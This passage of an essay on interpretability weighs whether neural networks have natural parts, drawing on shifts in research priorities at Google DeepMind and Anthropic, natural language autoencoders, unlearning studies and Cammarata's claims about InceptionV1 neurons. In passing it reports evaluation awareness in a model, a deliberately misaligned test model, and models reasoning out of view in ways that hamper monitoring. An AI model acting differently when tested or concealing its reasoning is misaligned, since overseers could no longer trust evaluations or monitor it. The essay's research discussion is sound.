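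The disagreement also affects how researchers judge their methods. Those looking for a network's real parts will check whether a method recovers known mechanisms in toy models and whether repeated runs agree, while those who want a tool will check whether it helps with a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how their team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said this change was influenced by Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

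A tool can do well on such a task without dividing a network into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. One of their tests is whether the method helps automated investigators work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and it does. If the second model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must carry much of the information in the activation, but the network need not have separate parts corresponding to the words.

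### Why useful tools don't settle the question

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team mainly aimed to fully understand networks' mechanisms, and hoped to do so by decomposing the networks into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The team did much of the original work on induction heads, so its new priorities are good evidence of how practice is changing.

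The change is much weaker evidence about whether networks have natural divisions, because Lindsey's reasons for it are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and some have behaved badly enough to need investigation. These would be good reasons to work on monitoring even if every network had exactly one correct decomposition. Nobody has yet produced a complete account of a large model's mechanisms, but that does not settle the matter either. A pluralist would expect this because they think there is no single account to find, and a realist would expect it because the networks are enormous and the methods are imperfect. The interest in several levels of abstraction also fits both views, since a realist can accept that every level has its own natural divisions.

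Practical success is just as ambiguous. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. This works because the model gives the stars' directions correctly, although it is wrong about their distances and about what is moving. A useful description of a network may also be right about some things and wrong about others. Researchers have to test it on questions it wasn't designed for to find out which.

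Practical aims can require an accurate account of mechanisms. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the model's wrong answers could have thought the methods had worked. The difference matters to a developer because somebody might later recover hidden knowledge, but the developer's interest doesn't determine whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

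Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers a new defense of natural divisions, arguing that a network's own neurons and circuits are its intelligible building blocks and that researchers gave up on them too soon. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it, but that after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% are.

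If this is right about the neuron, the researchers who labelled it "cats and cars" used their own categories and missed the network's. Their mistake didn't depend on what they wanted to explain, so correcting it favours the realist. But a neuron that people find easy to interpret isn't necessarily a natural unit, because ease of interpretation depends partly on the interpreter. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Cammarata's hypothesis would gain support if neurons were as useful for predicting the effects of new interventions, and what happens in separately trained networks, as they are for suggesting labels.
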